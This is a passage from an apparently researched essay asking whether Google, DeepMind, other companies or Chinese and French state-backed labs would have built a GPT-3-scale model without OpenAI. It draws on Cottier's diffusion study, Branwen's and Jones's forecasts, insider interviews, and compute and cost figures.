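For more than a year after GPT-3, the compute record barely rose. The next larger model in the table, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs announced in August 2021, used only about a fifth more compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have raised the record sevenfold by then. Later models caught up with the trend. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 gives between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025, growth averaged 4.2 times a year. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, still gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020.

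In hindsight, GPT-3 looks close to trend. It sits less than two months of growth above a straight line drawn from AlphaStar to Grok 4 on a logarithmic chart. But this comparison may understate how far ahead GPT-3 arrived. Later models may be so large partly because GPT-3 showed that scaling worked, and that would have raised the line. A trend through the models of the 2010s doesn't describe a world without OpenAI either, because it includes GPT-2 and OpenAI's game-playing systems.

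### From arriving early to speeding others up

Cottier started from the 11 months to estimate how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, then adjusted the figure by intuition. He lowered it to six months partly because a former Google engineer told him that the model had been impressive as engineering but not surprising. His other reason was that a trend in compute does not fully reflect leading companies' steadily growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI released the first GPT and Google released BERT, a model for understanding text. He widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

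How far ahead of trend GPT-3 arrived is a separate question from how much it influenced others. It would have sped up nobody if it had come a year early and been ignored, but even exactly on trend it could have changed every rival's plans by showing that a large enough model can pick up tasks from a few examples. What people noticed, and when, may matter more for influence than FLOP. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype and published no blog post with it, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their later peak. Searches took off in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began showing on Twitter that GPT-3 could write working code. Cottier could not tell whether rivals had reacted to this publicity, to the paper or to inside knowledge from before the paper came out.

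The anonymous researcher said that GPT-3 moved other laboratories ahead by about a year, but did not directly say when experts had expected such a model. Cottier used the remark both in his 11-month estimate, where he noted that it had little weight, and as evidence for the speed-up. Taken at face value, the remark supports a speed-up of 12 months rather than six.

Cottier gave the same estimate, six months with an interval of 1 to 18, for how long anyone else would have taken to reach GPT-3's capabilities if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. He was 90 per cent confident that the first model to outperform GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, which finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If GPT-3 sped DeepMind up by six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready around June 2021, 13 months after the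 paper. Matching GPT-3 within six months would have required a rival to work faster without OpenAI's papers than any rival did with them.

Gopher used about twice GPT-3's compute, so a model that only matched GPT-3 could have come somewhat sooner, but Cottier's evidence still fits a gap of about a year better than one of six months. Cottier asks about a world without GPT-3 or the scaling laws, but in the baseline where OpenAI does not scale, the January 2020 scaling laws paper is still public. Rivals could have used it, which should shorten the gap a little.

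### Whether anyone was about to build the same thing

The gap would be close to zero if another laboratory had been about to build its own GPT-3. Cottier found some signs of this. The scaling laws had been public for four months when GPT-3 appeared, just long enough for a team with models of GPT-2's size to prepare a much larger one, train it and publish the results. DeepMind had begun work on Gopher's predecessors before GPT-3 became public, and some people at OpenAI worried that a rival would build such a model first.

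Cottier nevertheless thought that independent discovery had played no significant part. Nobody announced another GPT-3-like model until the South Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. Such projects take much less than a year (Meta needed about 78 days to build its copy of GPT-3), so the teams that published in 2021 had probably started after seeing OpenAI's results. He also counted the 11 months as evidence that no rival was close, so this conclusion partly depends on the same uncertain number.

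A rival might have had a similar model almost ready and held it back, hoping to publish something more original. Cottier gave this less than even odds, since he expected the extra work to take under six months and no such paper appeared in that time. That argument is weak, because his own research shows that laboratories can delay publication for longer. DeepMind published Gopher 12 months after training it, and he estimated that DeepMind could have published it nine months sooner. The absence of papers in 2020 shows that no rival wanted to publish a GPT-3-like model that year, but it is much weaker evidence that no rival had one.

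### The delay before OpenAI published

OpenAI also delayed publishing GPT-3. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that the model finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allowed about three months for testing the model and writing the paper, which leaves a delay of about four months. A senior member of OpenAI confirmed in an interview that the company had delayed the paper, partly because of concerns about AGI, but added that a delay of months "doesn't really count".

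If the paper had appeared in January 2020, GPT-3 would have been four months further ahead of every trend, and Cottier's estimate would be 15 months instead of 11. If the guess about October 2019 is right, GPT-3 already existed when the scaling laws became public, and a baseline in which OpenAI decides against scaling has to diverge from actual history by the middle of 2019 rather than in early 2020. Rivals would then have had less money committed to language models and no published scaling laws to persuade them, at least for the first few months.

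Cottier thought the four-month delay had probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly. He also found it plausible that OpenAI could have waited longer and still published first, but he did not have enough evidence to be confident. The senior member of OpenAI remembered the wait as nerve-racking, because the delay would have hurt OpenAI badly if a rival had published in the meantime.

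## Whether Google and DeepMind would have scaled without OpenAI

Google is the obvious candidate to have taken OpenAI's place. Its researchers invented the transformer, and its parent company, Alphabet, also owned DeepMind. In early 2020 Google and DeepMind clearly had the ability to train a very large model. But the people who controlled the chips also had to believe the model was worth the cost, and the evidence on whether they did is mixed. Outsiders would learn of the model only if the company published or released it, and both companies were slow to show outsiders what they had.

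### The ability to train large models

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (largest version) | Google | June 2017 | 0.2 billion | Dense |
| BERT (largest version) | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 billion | Dense |
| T5 (largest version) | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Dense |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion | Sparse |
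| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1,600 billion | Sparse |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 billion | Dense |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Dense |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | Dense |

GShard, a sparse translation model, had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but only a small part of the network works on each token, so it took far less compute to train than a dense model like GPT-3 would at the same size. It does show that by mid-2020 Google's engineers could spread one very large model across thousands of chips. T5 is better evidence of how fast Google could scale dense models, since it came out eight months after GPT-2 and was about seven times larger.

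Google also made its own chips. In a December talk, Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), Google's co-founder recalled that the company had started with graphics chips, moved on to reprogrammable ones and then designed its own tensor processing units (TPUs) about 12 years earlier. DeepMind trained Gopher in one of Google's data centres for 920 hours in November and December 2020, using a generation of TPU that Google had announced in 2018. Gopher took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the same chips could have supplied GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in about 490 hours, or three weeks.

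Google and DeepMind could also have afforded to train a model like GPT-3, since Google's Meena and DeepMind's AlphaStar had each already used about a third as much compute. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked with models such as BERT, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources to do it even before OpenAI", but was less sure that it would have been a priority.

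### The conviction that scale was worth paying for

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that Google Brain (then Google's main AI research group) and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to copy GPT-3, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea, and that it had built GShard mostly because something similar could be used in Google Translate.

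In Branwen's view, DeepMind expected to need very large models, but it planned to reach general intelligence piece by piece, working out how to imitate each function of a mammal's brain and scaling up each piece once the design was right. That might take another ten or twenty years, and with Google's income behind it, DeepMind had no reason to hurry. OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's methods, so it had little to lose by gambling on a different approach.

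Branwen was an outsider who based this view on published work and on the scorn for scaling he saw among researchers on Twitter. Andy Jones, also an outsider, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His July 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?* predicted projects 100 times larger, with "timelines measured in months".

Jones's readers disagreed about whether Google had a reason to build a large model. One pointed out that GPT-3 probably cost much more to run than the text prediction in Gmail, and doubted that many people at Google could approve a $15 million project. Another replied that a model like GPT-3 could summarise web pages and advertisements for Google's search engine, where a small improvement might be worth billions. So there was a commercial case for a large model, but someone at Google had to argue for the project.

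In August 2020 Branwen debated the question on a forum with someone who thought that scaling would hardly slow down if OpenAI changed direction. This person argued that companies already knew bigger models worked better. Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model as little more than an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have trained its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to test its own software. In this person's view, companies didn't need a theory of intelligence to justify spending less than $5 million on a better product. Without OpenAI, the person predicted, other companies would scale up "one paper at a time" and arrive "at best a handful of years" later.

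Branwen replied that companies can ignore an obvious improvement for a very long time. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only about $1,000 of hardware. Many companies could have afforded something like it years or even decades earlier, but none tried. The less people believe in an idea, the cheaper it has to become before anyone tests it. His opponent answered that it is hard to be fanatical without results, and that AI had plenty of results by 2020.

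Branwen and his opponent also disagreed about whether a few years mattered. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, had long projected AGI for around 2028. On that schedule, a two-year delay in 2020 would have been a quarter of the time remaining, and Branwen said a gap of this size would decide who got there first. His opponent compared OpenAI getting there in 2024 with someone else getting there in 2026, and did not think the difference would matter much to alignment research, the effort to make AI do what people intend. Anyone who agrees with the opponent should also think that the early-scaling bet did little harm.

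### How the forecasts turned out

Jones overestimated both how much training runs would grow and how quickly. Gopher used about twice GPT-3's compute. PaLM, which appeared 20 months after Jones's forecast, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's total. Even GPT-4, released nearly three years after GPT-3, used only about 65 times GPT-3's compute.

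Nine months after writing the post, Jones called it "shrill". He said he had wrongly assumed that his own alarm was typical, since he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety. He still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but said that persuading the people with the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". This conceded a point to Branwen, who had said all along that money was not the obstacle.

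Branwen's forecast held up for only a few months. On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that nobody had announced a dense model larger than Turing-NLG, let alone one as large as GPT-3. DeepMind began training Gopher the following month. In 2021 he still wrote that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling, although by then DeepMind had finished Gopher and was keeping it secret.

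In a 2022 comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Branwen accepted that both groups had "moved enormously towards scaling" since GPT-3, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. In 2020, he had thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. *The Scaling Hypothesis* now includes a note, added in October 2025, with the answer "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would start one.

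The forum forecast of "a handful of years" now looks too long as well, at least for a model that is kept private. Even without the six-month speed-up that Cottier estimated, Gopher would have been ready about 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. But nobody can check the forecast directly, because it was about what would happen if OpenAI stopped, and in reality Google and DeepMind had GPT-3 as an example throughout.

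*Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) reported DeepMind's findings from Gopher. It compared models ranging from tens of millions to 280 billion parameters on 152 tasks, and the largest beat the previous best results on most of them. Scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, was a co-author. A laboratory that expected to need both scale and new ideas could have found support for both in these results.

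### What insiders said afterwards

The best evidence about DeepMind comes from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019 and is the last author of the Gopher paper. Irving told Cottier that people who later worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted models that could communicate well enough to try out certain alignment methods. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but did not make clear whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the paper or from the publicity that followed.

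Irving was in a position to know, and his account doesn't obviously flatter his employer, since someone who wanted DeepMind to look independent would have left out the push. His account also weakens Branwen's argument, because a laboratory can train a very large model without believing that scale leads to AGI if it has another use for the model. But Irving's account doesn't establish how large DeepMind's models would have become without the push. A group that wanted a model for safety experiments might have stopped well short of 280 billion parameters.

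For Google, the most detailed account comes from David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models and helped run Google Brain. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an early 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he described the Brain Credit Marketplace, which gave each researcher credits to buy time on chips at prices that depended on demand. Anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

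By Luan's account, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had plenty of conviction about scaling and was already talking about trillion-parameter models at Google in 2017. Luan thought Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its TPUs. But no manager at Google had the authority to take chips from many small projects and give them to one large one.

Luan is a valuable witness because he worked at both OpenAI and Google, but he was at OpenAI while it trained GPT-3. He saw Google's credit system from the inside only later, in roughly 2021, and inferred that it had held Google back before then. He was also running a start-up by the time of the interview, and his story of a focused small company beating a disorganised giant suits a start-up founder. Still, if chips were that hard to gather at Google after GPT-3 had shown what they could do, they were probably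 no easier to gather before. Google did eventually gather enough to train PaLM, which came out within a few months of Luan's departure.

Brin put the blame higher up, saying in the Stanford eCorner talk that Google "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer paper by not taking the work seriously enough or investing enough in computing power for it. He called OpenAI's decision to run with the idea "a super smart insight". The admission carries some weight, but it is also fairly comfortable for a founder to make, because it implies that Google had the talent and the technology all along. Brin had given up his executive role at Alphabet in December 2019, so he was not running the company in the months when it could have matched GPT-3.

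Turc thought somebody else would "inevitably" have reached GPT-3's scale, but could not guess when. As an engineer, Turc would have known what surprised colleagues, but not necessarily what executives planned to fund.

All four spoke after the event. Hindsight makes it easy to think, as Turc did, that a model like GPT-3 was bound to come. It also makes Google's failure to build one look like an obvious blunder, as it did to Brin, though spreading chips among many small projects was an ordinary way to run a research group in 2019. Those who mention resources agree that Google had enough. Luan and Brin disagree about what went wrong, and the cause affects how long the delay would have lasted. Executives can change a company's priorities within weeks of seeing an impressive result, from OpenAI or anyone else, but changing how hundreds of researchers share chips probably takes longer.

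### The willingness to release

Google and DeepMind gave outsiders little access to the large models they had. Brin said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Google described Meena in January 2020 and demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 without letting the public use either. DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper and withheld the model's training code, data and parameters. Irving said DeepMind wanted to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further alignment work. OpenAI, by contrast, began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

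By 2022 Branwen thought that Google and DeepMind had believers in scaling but seemed unable to turn the research into public products, and that this had become the bigger difference. Researchers kept leaving for start-ups where they could build such products.

The baseline in which OpenAI does not scale therefore needs one date for when Google or DeepMind would have had a GPT-3-like model and another for when everyone else would have found out. If Gopher had been ready in June 2021 and DeepMind had again waited a year, the paper would have come out in June 2022, about two years after GPT-3's. Google published LaMDA's size and methods in January 2022, and a six-month delay would have moved that to July 2022. These dates are rough. Without OpenAI's paper to compete with, DeepMind might have published sooner to claim the discovery, or felt even less pressure to publish.

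If Google had built a large model and kept it hidden out of caution, other companies would have had less reason to start their own projects than GPT-3 gave them, so there would have been less of the race that critics blame on OpenAI. But legislators and the public would also have had no early experience of such systems, and defenders of the bet count that experience among its main benefits.

### What OpenAI's founders assumed about Google

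OpenAI's founders had a baseline in mind from the start. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Musk gave a similar account under oath eleven years later, in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he testified on 28 April that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance". Both men had reasons to stress the threat. Altman was asking for Musk's help in 2015, and Musk was trying to show in 2026 that he had founded a charity for the public good. OpenAI's lawyer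 also described Google as the rival, telling the jury that Musk really cared about winning the race with it.

The founders' assumption is much weaker than the one the bet needs. Someone can be nearly certain that AI will arrive eventually and still have no idea whether Google would train a model like GPT-3 by 2021. In a February 2016 email, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule is sensible for a company deciding how hard to work but bad for deciding whether to join a race, because the more certain it seems that a rival will build something dangerous anyway, the less harmful it seems to build it first.

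When OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan still feared that Google would finish first. He told Latent Space that he woke up stressed every day, convinced that OpenAI was probably repeating Shazeer's work. Google's chips, its researchers and Shazeer's public enthusiasm for huge models gave him good reason to worry. Luan later decided that Google had been nowhere near as close as he feared, but people at OpenAI could reasonably have thought at the time that others would probably scale soon.

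### How OpenAI changed Google before 2020

By 2020 OpenAI had been affecting Google for more than four years, at first through hiring. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team the next day. The information was second-hand, but OpenAI took it seriously enough to raise each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch. Two months later OpenAI was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, a leading Google Brain researcher who earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. It expected Google to fight to keep him.

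The most important person to leave Google for OpenAI was Ilya Sutskever, who became one of the strongest believers in scaling. Brin mentioned the loss in his 2025 talk. But Sutskever's conviction seems to have grown at OpenAI, as its experiments succeeded. In February 2016 he wrote to Musk that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", and that large computer clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role" than talented people. Had he stayed at Google, he might have come to the same view and won over its executives, or had the same difficulty getting chips as Shazeer.

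Google also compared its models with OpenAI's. It made the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to allow a direct comparison, and when it announced Meena, it advertised that the model had 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2. T5, released eight months after GPT-2, may also have been a response to OpenAI, though Shazeer, who co-wrote the T5 paper, had wanted far larger models since before either GPT existed.

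T5 and Meena are fair evidence of where Google was heading in the baseline where OpenAI stops scaling in early 2020, because both already existed by then. They are poor evidence about a world in which Altman and Musk never founded OpenAI, because Google might have kept Sutskever but would have had no GPT-2 to outdo.

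## Whether other companies or states would have scaled

Outside Google and DeepMind, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) had announced language models several times larger than GPT-2 before May 2020. The companies and public projects that later built something like GPT-3 started after seeing OpenAI's example, so it is hard to tell what they would have done without it.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters |
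|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| BlenderBot | Facebook | April 2020 | 9.4 billion |
| **GPT-3** | **OpenAI** | **May 2020** | **175 billion** |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others | April 2021 | 207 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
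| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion |

### Nvidia and Microsoft before GPT-3

Megatron-LM closely followed the design of GPT-2 but was about five and a half times as large. Google's T5 and then Microsoft's Turing-NLG each raised the record for model size by roughly a third to a half, and GPT-3 then raised it tenfold.

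From GPT-2 in February 2019 to Turing-NLG a year later, the size of the largest dense language model grew about elevenfold. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters around the end of January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. But GPT-2 was OpenAI's own model, and growth between two models from other companies, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, was only about 5.6-fold a year. That slower rate moves the date to June 2021.

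These dates are rough, because they are based on the parameter counts of a handful of models, not on training compute. They also assume that companies would have kept paying for larger models. Microsoft and Nvidia didn't announce a larger dense language model until Megatron-Turing NLG, 20 months after Turing-NLG, even though GPT-3 had shown in the meantime what such a model could do. Cottier doubted that they would have built a model that large if GPT-3 had disappointed.

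Nvidia had a commercial reason to encourage scaling, since it sells the chips used to train large models. It published the code for Megatron-LM but not the trained model, so anyone who wanted to use one had to train it, which could bring Nvidia more chip sales. The prospect of those sales was a good reason to show that large models are practical, but a weaker reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model of its own.

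If OpenAI had decided against scaling, Microsoft would probably have been the most likely company outside Google and DeepMind to do it instead. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the cluster of chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, so it would have had spare chips. It also had a team that had just set the record for model size. But Microsoft had chosen to back OpenAI's research instead of making the same bet itself, and there is no public evidence that it planned a tenfold increase in model size.

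### Models begun after GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's study, counts nine GPT-3-like models that appeared after GPT-3 and before OPT-175B. It classes all nine as incremental research, meaning that the developers modified a known method. Naver, for example, trained its model mainly on Korean, and AI21 Labs split text into tokens differently. Developers have good reasons to do this even when they could make an exact copy, because a new result attracts more attention and is easier to publish.

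The sizes of these models suggest imitation. Before May 2020, the largest dense language models had between 8 and 17 billion parameters. Five of the later models in the table have between 175 and 207 billion. Companies that each worked from the scaling laws independently, with different budgets and languages, would be unlikely to choose nearly the same size.

A company that followed GPT-3 showed that it had the money and skill to build such a model, but not that it would have built one first. OpenAI had already answered the most difficult question, which was whether a tenfold increase in scale would be worth the cost. AI21 Labs, for example, had raised only about $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo. A start-up of that size could hardly have justified such an expensive model to its investors without GPT-3 as a precedent.

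Naver is slightly more likely to have intended to scale before it saw GPT-3. It brought in a new supercomputer in October 2020, five months after GPT-3, and such machines take time to order and install, so it may have planned the purchase before GPT-3 came out. Even if it did, it may not have planned to train a model as large as HyperCLOVA, which has 204 billion parameters. HyperCLOVA's training compute is also uncertain. One database gives 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, while Naver's figures for parameters and tokens imply about 6.9 × 10²³. Cottier gave even odds that HyperCLOVA was at least as capable as GPT-3.

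Meta's researchers published OPT-175B almost two years after GPT-3 and described it as primarily a replication of that model. Cottier at first judged the two about equally good, since OPT-175B scored only about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 tests. In January 2023 he added that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, even a company as large as Meta, working from the published method, had not fully caught up after almost two years.

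### What held others back

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was computing power. Every developer that succeeded had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on it. He estimated that an average project's total compute cost was 16 times its salary cost, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 81 times. Data was cheap by comparison, and collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost perhaps $660,000.

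Followers paid much less than OpenAI had. Cottier estimates that all the computing behind Meta's OPT-175B cost $6 million, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used, and it seems to have used more of its chips' capacity. A company that went first in 2020 would have paid closer to what OpenAI did, without knowing whether the result would be worth having.

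Engineering skill was the next obstacle. Training a very large model requires splitting it across hundreds or thousands of chips and diagnosing failed runs. This work is quite different from designing a model, and universities struggle to hire people who can do it. *EleutherAI* (2022), an account of the volunteer group's work, reports that an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM performed far worse than much smaller models, which shows how much execution matters.

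A larger budget could make up for some lack of skill. Cottier estimated that with about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022, because a team with that budget would have had to get nearly everything right. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience between them might have managed it, since they could have afforded failed runs and less efficient code.

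A lack of money or skill would not have stopped Microsoft, Nvidia or Meta. Rethink Priorities attributed the delay at Google and DeepMind to a failure to see how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. The same explanation probably applies to other large companies. Universities, start-ups and volunteers, however, did face barriers of money and skill, which were higher in 2020 than they became later.

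### What helped them follow

Cottier ranks three things that sped up the followers: publicity about GPT-3, computing power that someone else paid for, and free software for training large models. At least the first would not have existed without GPT-3.

The publicity, which was international, would have disappeared. Google's figures for 2020 show that GPT-3 made up a larger share of searches in China than anywhere else, with South Korea second and the United States seventeenth. The Chinese figure may overstate interest there, since China blocks Google's search engine and the few people who reach it are probably more technical than most. The first rivals to announce models of about GPT-3's size were Chinese and South Korean.

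Sponsors would also have donated much less computing, because they were responding to demand for such models. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, gave EleutherAI free use of its chips partly to learn what people would need to train large language models.

Of the things later developers relied on, the software is the most likely to have existed without GPT-3. Nvidia released the Megatron-LM code in September 2019, before GPT-3, and developers later used it for OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. A student who had replicated GPT-2 said that a high-school student could do the same with this code and enough money. But the research on using it efficiently across thousands of chips came out in April 2021, after GPT-3, and Nvidia might have had less reason to do it if nobody had wanted to train a similar model.

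OpenAI also published many of GPT-3's training settings. Cottier estimated that knowing all such settings saves a developer about 8 per cent of the total compute, because less trial and error is needed. EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to search for its own.

### EleutherAI and Anthropic

EleutherAI was a group of volunteers formed in July 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that more than 99 per cent of any damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". It also cited an OpenAI estimate that the company's lead over anyone copying it was about six months at best.

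EleutherAI was defending its plan to release a large model, so it had a reason to present the spread of such models as unstoppable. As evidence, it listed six projects by well-funded developers. Only two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came before GPT-3, and each had less than a tenth of its parameters. The list supports the claim that nobody could contain the method after May 2020, but it doesn't show that others were about to discover the method themselves.

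EleutherAI never matched GPT-3. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the group until CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B then trained on about 400 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-3's total. Sid Black, the model's main developer, estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had enough skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this overconfident but still put the chance above 20 per cent.

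EleutherAI was willing to copy frontier models but not to go beyond them. It said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do. After GPT-NeoX-20B, several leaders left, and by the end of 2022 other groups had released models as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI then decided it no longer needed to train ever larger models for others to use, and turned mainly to studying how existing ones work. Without GPT-3, the group would have had nothing to copy and probably would not have formed.

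Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, doesn't count as an independent replacement either, because its founders came from OpenAI and included leading members of the team behind GPT-3. A commenter on Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after the company started. If that is right, people who knew the method could rebuild the model quickly elsewhere.

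In the baseline where OpenAI does not scale, the length of the delay may depend on why it didn't. If OpenAI's leaders had refused to train GPT-3 while its researchers still wanted to, some of those researchers might have left earlier and found another backer. The delay could have been quite short, even if no other company had been planning such a model. If the researchers themselves had lost faith in scaling, people without their experience would have had to build the model instead.

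### State-backed models in China and France

Cottier found no government laboratory directly involved in the nine models he studied in detail. The only government involvement was funding for PanGu-α and BLOOM. He suspected governments lacked the right people and would struggle to recruit them, because companies offered better pay, more prestige and less bureaucracy. He could not rule out secret projects by intelligence agencies, but knew of none.

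That finding depends on what counts as a government laboratory. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, and describes three state-sponsored laboratories as often funding or directly building them. One was Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which worked on PanGu-α with Huawei, Peking University and the company Recurrent AI. Another was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which China's science ministry and the city of Beijing sponsor. These laboratories brought together public money, academics and companies, so calling their models purely private or purely governmental is misleading.

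PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers stopped training after about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, so it used roughly a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier thought it equally likely that they ran out of time, ran out of money or hit a technical problem they could not solve. The project had state support but still did not complete a full-sized training run.

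BAAI's best-known project, Wu Dao 2.0, also looked larger than it was. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of models for text, images and other tasks, although English-language news reports in 2021 presented it as a single model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. They also found that no paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. At least one model in the series was sparse, so the parameter count is weak evidence of how much compute was used in training.

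In France, two public research agencies gave the BigScience project about €3 million of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer to train BLOOM. The company Hugging Face did much to start the project, and volunteers from universities and companies contributed. BigScience said it wanted to extend full access to large language models beyond a few companies. France was paying for an open alternative to models like GPT-3, and there would have been little need for one without those models.

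### Whether China was following or leading

The dates suggest that China was following. The earliest model in Ding and Xiao's sample, from BAAI and Tsinghua University, came out in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. They describe it as China's first large pre-trained model, but it had only 2.6 billion parameters and used about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, which did match GPT-3's compute, appeared 17 months after GPT-3, and its developers compared the two directly. (Ding and Xiao also describe Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan as matching GPT-3, but their own table gives it about a seventh of the compute.)

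GPT-3 also changed how Chinese researchers talked about language models. OpenAI did not offer access in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". The expert also called training large models an arms race and said BAAI had a duty to release its own. This is one person's view in a promotional video, but it illustrates how an American model could create a political reason to build a Chinese one, and that reason would have been weaker without GPT-3.

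China did not lead the next wave either. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says in its commentary *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* that heavy state regulation delayed the country's answer to ChatGPT. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, though the list of approved models later grew to 117. By then the private sector led the vast majority of development, according to NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*. The Chinese state could therefore speed up some projects through funding while slowing their release to the public.

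With GPT-3 as a guide, Chinese developers took 17 months to publish a model that clearly matched its training compute. There is little reason to think they would have done so sooner without that guide. If other countries had also not tried large models, China might still have been first, in a rush several years later.

### What a state would have needed to go first

OpenAI's computing bill for GPT-3 was small compared with what states spend on large scientific instruments. In China, Peng Cheng Laboratory and BAAI, both founded in 2018, could concentrate money on one project instead of spreading it over many small research grants. But someone in charge would have had to believe in scaling strongly enough to do this before anyone had shown that it worked, and no Chinese project before May 2020 suggests that anyone did.

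Chips were not an absolute barrier for Chinese developers in 2020. Baidu's researchers estimated that 2,048 of Nvidia's V100s could supply almost exactly GPT-3's training compute in 28 days, and large Chinese companies could still buy such chips freely. The United States did not restrict exports of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips until October 2022. If the restrictions had come at the same time in a world without GPT-3, a Chinese developer that waited until then would have faced an obstacle that one starting in 2020 would not have.

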